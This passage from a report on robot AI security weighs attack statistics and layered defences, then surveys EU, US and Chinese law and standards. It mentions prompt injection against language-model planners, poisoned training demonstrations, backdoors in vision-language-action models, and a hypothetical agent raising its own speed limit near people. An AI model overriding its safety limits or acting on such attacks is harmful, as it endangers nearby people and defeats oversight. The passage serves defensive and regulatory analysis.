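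However, the small number of recorded attacks is weak evidence of a low attack rate, because few such robots are in use. Suppose 7,000 humanoids, about as many as makers sold for commercial and professional use in 2025, had each worked for a year without an attack. Even if attacks were independent and none went unnoticed, the true rate could still be as high as three attacks per 7,000 robots a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million robots would suffer about 430 attacks a year. If people recognised only one attack in ten, this upper limit would be ten times as high.

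Attacks are also easy to mistake for ordinary failures. When thousands of robots share a flaw, attacks on them are not independent, because one attacker could reach all of them on the same day after years without an incident.

The objection should still influence which controls developers pay for first. Logs, independent stops and records of training data also help to prevent or explain ordinary accidents, so they are worth having even if no one attacks the system. A limit on how many demonstrations one person may contribute mainly guards against deliberate poisoning, so the case for it depends much more on how likely poisoning is.

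### Untested combinations

The calculation with three checks multiplies their miss rates as if they had been measured together on one robot. Researchers have usually tested defences one at a time, on different robots and against different attacks, so the combined miss rate could be much higher than the product. Liu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. A system can be unsafe even when each step looks reasonable, and they call for research into which guarantees still hold as untrusted data pass from a filter to a planner, a verifier and a controller.

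Combining defences can also disrupt normal work. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 1% of safe tasks, together they stop about 3% (1 − 0.99³). Using independent checks therefore reduces missed attacks but adds false stops. Feng and colleagues warn that encryption, authentication and inspection can also add delay, which is dangerous when a controller must respond in real time.

Only an experiment could answer this objection convincingly, and a cheap robot arm makes one affordable. Three defences, each switched on or off, give eight combinations. Testing each combination 100 times against each of five attacks would take 4,000 attempts, or about 33 hours at 30 seconds each, plus the time to reset the scene. A further 800 trials with harmless tasks would measure how often the defences stop the arm unnecessarily. Six defences would need 32,000 attempts and about 267 hours for the attacks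 alone, so a larger study would have to begin in a simulator.

Even the small version, which would include 500 attempts with all three defences switched on, could reveal a shared weakness. If each defence independently missed 10% of attacks, probably no more than two of those attempts would succeed. A shared fault like the one in the camera example would let through about 25, and their recordings would help locate the fault.

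## What laws and standards require of makers and operators

A robot maker cannot choose its defences by cost alone, because the law requires some of them. In the European Union (EU), three acts matter most for robots:

- The Machinery Regulation, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers the safety of machines.
- The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks.
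- The AI Act covers artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how it applies to machinery.

Technical standards and government guidance add detail, but nobody has to follow them unless a law or a contract requires it. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Binding? | Date |
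|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes | In application since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and vulnerability handling | Yes | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Yes, once the Commission adopts them | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | No | 2025 edition |
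| IEC 62443 (security of industrial control systems) | No | Series published in parts |
| ISO standard for self-balancing industrial robots | No | Committee draft |
| Government guidance on secure AI | No | 2023 and 2025 |

### Corruption and self-evolving behaviour in machines

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that did not mention deliberate attacks on control systems. It requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The maker must also protect the software and data that the machine's safety depends on against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must record evidence of any change to its software or configuration, and a log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

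Some of these duties apply directly to the attacks on robots described earlier. Neither connecting another device, even a remote one, nor losing the network connection may create a hazard. A robot arm that runs its model on a distant server therefore needs a safe fallback for when the server stops responding. The maker also sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. An AI agent that could raise its own speed limit near people would probably break this rule.

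Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must record data on how it reaches decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

The Regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps training on its own logs clearly qualifies. A VLA with fixed weights is harder to classify, because it learned its behaviour from data but does not change after the sale. The rules on risk assessment refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which favours the narrower reading that only machines whose behaviour changes after the sale qualify.

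An outside body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform a safety function. A learned person detector that triggers a protective stop could need this assessment, but the vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the robot's arm would not, as long as other components perform the safety functions.

### Secure design, updates and reporting

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to assess cybersecurity risks from planning to maintenance, including risks to users' health and safety. Products must have secure default settings, control access and protect their commands, programs and data from unauthorised changes, where the assessment shows that each requirement applies. Makers must list the product's software components, though they need not publish the list, and must let users permanently erase their data.

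The maker must handle vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, so a robot built to work for seven years needs about seven years of support. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years.

Where applicable, a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a requirement that is hard to apply to foundation models. A maker can add a missing login, but nobody knows how to make a language-model planner immune to prompt injection. If authorities treated that weakness as a known exploitable vulnerability, they could keep almost every robot with such a planner off the market. It would be more workable for them to accept the weakness where limits outside the model prevent harm.

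The Act mentions data poisoning only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains the law but creates no duties. The recital lists poisoning and adversarial attacks among the risks that makers of high-risk AI products should assess.

The reporting duty already applies, even to products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its robots must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, such as malicious code in the maker's update channel, the final report is due within a month.

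A researcher's good-faith discovery of a flaw does not by itself trigger the duty to report, so Laflamme's discovery of the Unitree G1 flaws would not have required a report even if he had made it after the duty began. Once attackers exploit a flaw, the maker has to report it, even in a product it no longer supports, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Act also covers remote components without which the product would not work. This probably includes a maker's own cloud service for running the VLA, but probably not a server that the owner rents independently. The Commission's July 2026 guidance on such questions is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

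Since August 2025, EU radio-equipment rules have required makers of internet-connected devices, including robots that connect through Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, to protect networks and any personal data the devices handle.

### The AI Act's new route into machinery

Under the original AI Act, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly. Under the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to this AI, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

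The change was a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Parliament had wanted to move AI requirements into sector law for every type of regulated product, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final text does so only for machinery.

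The AI Act's cybersecurity article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to mislead a model. The Commission has to reflect that article in the new machinery requirements, which should give EU machinery law its first explicit rules on these attacks. Until then, makers have only a general duty to ensure that their machinery withstands foreseeable malicious attempts. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risk prevention, notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, but the Regulation's essential requirements still apply in full. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that products following them meet the legal requirements they cover. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, without harmonised standards, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards.

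The new requirements may not cover the model that moves the robot. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. The omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. The tabletop arm's VLA is meant to move bricks, so it doesn't meet the first criterion. A VLA in a heavy humanoid might meet the second, because its failure could injure somebody.

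Even that VLA might not count as high-risk, because the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of machine learning only where it performs a safety function. A small model that detects people could therefore be high-risk even though the large model that moves a heavy arm towards them is not. The whole machine would still have to be safe, but its maker would have no AI-specific duty to examine the VLA's training data.

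### Standards for industrial and walking robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine because it has no specific job until somebody attaches a gripper and assigns it a task. The second part covers the finished application and the cell around it.

The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements to both parts. The component maker IDEC lists a new cybersecurity clause for robot applications. For the robot itself, the American standards organisation ANSI describes the scope as cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". That includes a false command that makes the arm hit someone, but not a leak of camera images that cannot hurt anyone. The first part also excludes consumer robots, medical robots and service robots in places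 open to the public, so it would not cover an arm sold for home use.

The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems divide security work among component makers, system integrators and plant operators. An operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. In a factory, one zone might contain a robot arm and its safety controller, and another the office computers.

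The series also defines four security levels by the threat a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 4 covers a highly motivated attacker with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. Buyers can use these levels to specify how much protection a robot needs. But the standards were designed around conventional control systems, so a robot could meet every requirement on passwords, networks and updates and still run a model with a backdoor.

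The ISO standard for self-balancing industrial robots is still a committee draft. Makers of walking robots must still meet the Machinery Regulation, which requires machines to be stable enough not to fall or move uncontrollably and emergency stops not to create additional risks. There is no agreed method for showing that a humanoid meets these requirements, such as how hard a tester should push it or where it may fall.

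### Government guidance

British and American cybersecurity agencies published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with international partners in November 2023. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They advise developers to check their suppliers, document data and models, protect model weights and monitor systems in use. They apply to AI in general and do not explain how to inspect a robot demonstration or stop a moving arm.

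In December 2025, American and Australian agencies and their partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. The principles advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to plan for the AI's failure and to be very wary of letting language models make safety decisions. An AI planner that proposes the order of a robot arm's tasks is compatible with this advice if a conventional safety controller decides when the arm must stop.

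### The United States and China

The United States has no single federal product law for robots comparable to the EU's. Employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm, but the federal workplace safety regulator has traditionally had no standard specifically for robots. The national robot standard, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218 and is voluntary, as is the government's AI Risk Management Framework. Some states go further, such as California, which has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. This requirement helps against a default password shared by every robot but gives little guidance on a poisoned model.

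China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply to robots and other connected products. Since September 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. This duty is broader than the EU's because it applies even when there has been no attack. The requirement could alert the government to flaws sooner, but it also gives the government a collection of unpatched flaws that attackers would want.

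China is also developing standards specifically for these robots. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) cites a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, which a technical committee of the industry ministry released on 28 February 2026. A standard system sets out which standards a field needs and how they fit together, but does not itself oblige makers to do anything.

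### Who answers for the tabletop arm

Suppose that in 2028 a company in the EU sells a small workshop the tabletop arm with a gripper, two cameras and a SmolVLA fine-tuned to sort bricks. The company counts as the manufacturer, even though strangers recorded the demonstrations and Hugging Face published the original model.

| Item | Who answers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Whoever publishes or uses recordings of identifiable people, under data-protection law | No product rule obliges volunteers to keep out poisoned episodes |
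| Downloaded model | The seller, who must take care when building in other people's components | The law does not specify how to check a model for a backdoor |
| Integration | The seller, as manufacturer of the finished machine | The workshop may later load a different model |
| Updates | The seller, normally for at least five years | The model's original publisher may stop maintaining it earlier |
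| Workplace | The workshop, as employer | It depends on the seller for information about the risks |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires due diligence even for free components supplied non-commercially, which most likely includes a downloaded model. Checking the publisher's signature would be an obvious minimum, but it is unclear whether a court would also expect the seller to investigate the training data.

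The seller may also have to compensate people for harm. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured worker could therefore claim against the company that sold the arm with SmolVLA inside, but probably not against a hobbyist who shared a modified version of the model for free.

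Replacing the model makes the workshop responsible as a manufacturer only if the change is a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, this means a change that the original maker did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, and that requires new guards, new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. A new VLA that swings the arm into an area where people stand might qualify, but one with a backdoor that puts bricks in the wrong tray would not. If the seller advertised that the arm could run any downloaded model, it would be hard to argue that the seller had not foreseen the change.

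The rules are weaker still for a hobbyist who assembles the arm and downloads the model at home. There may be no seller of a finished machine, and a non-professional who modifies a machine for personal use does not become its manufacturer. The Regulation also excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

No rule clearly covers data collection. Data-protection law protects the people in a recording, but not those who may later stand next to a robot trained on it. The machinery requirements due by 2028 should address training data, but only for high-risk AI, which may leave out the vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves a robot's arm. Retirement is partly covered, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to provide instructions for secure disposal and a way to erase data, though the owner still has to follow the instructions.

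### New rules or adapted ones

Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, examined policies in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom and concluded that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient. They call for mandatory testing and certification and for clearer liability. Besides injuries, they warn of mass surveillance and economic disruption, which machine-safety law was not designed to prevent. Industrial rules also tend to be written for known tasks and trained staff, whereas a household robot may receive a new task every few minutes from anyone in the room.

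The best argument for adapting product-safety law is that it regulates the result rather than the technology. A control system must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, whether the attacker uses a forged message, a printed sign or a poisoned demonstration. A law written in 2023 around jailbreaks might not have covered backdoors triggered by the position of a robot's joints, but this general duty covers them as soon as research makes them foreseeable.

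Product-safety law also has inspectors, accident records and assessment bodies, which a new regime would have to build, and that can take a long time. Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements because the standards and the national assessment systems were not ready. A separate robot act would probably need many of the same specialists and could give makers two overlapping sets of paperwork for one machine.

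Existing law could provide the mandatory certification that Perlo and colleagues want. The Machinery Regulation lets the Commission add a type of machine to the list of those that need an outside assessment, without a new act of Parliament. The machine must present a serious inherent risk and meet one further condition, such as uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology. Humanoids that work near people could plausibly meet both. Their VLAs might then count as high-risk AI, because a failure could endanger people and the machine would need an outside assessment. If so, the coming rules on data and model poisoning would apply to them.

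This route still has two difficulties. The Commission has to consider accident data covering at least four years, and few humanoids have been in use that long. An outside assessor, like any other tester, also cannot practically run enough trials to rule out a hidden trigger. A new statute would not solve the second problem, so under both approaches certification should include records of the training data and barriers that work without the model.

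Adapting the present rules looks like the quicker and more reliable way to address physical injuries, provided that the Commission uses its power to extend the list of machines. Perlo and colleagues have the stronger argument on surveillance and economic disruption. Neither a longer list nor a certificate for the finished robot would place a legal duty on volunteers who upload demonstrations, and such a duty could end much of the sharing. A more practical rule would require any company that sells a robot to keep records of the demonstrations used to train its model, including those it downloaded for free.
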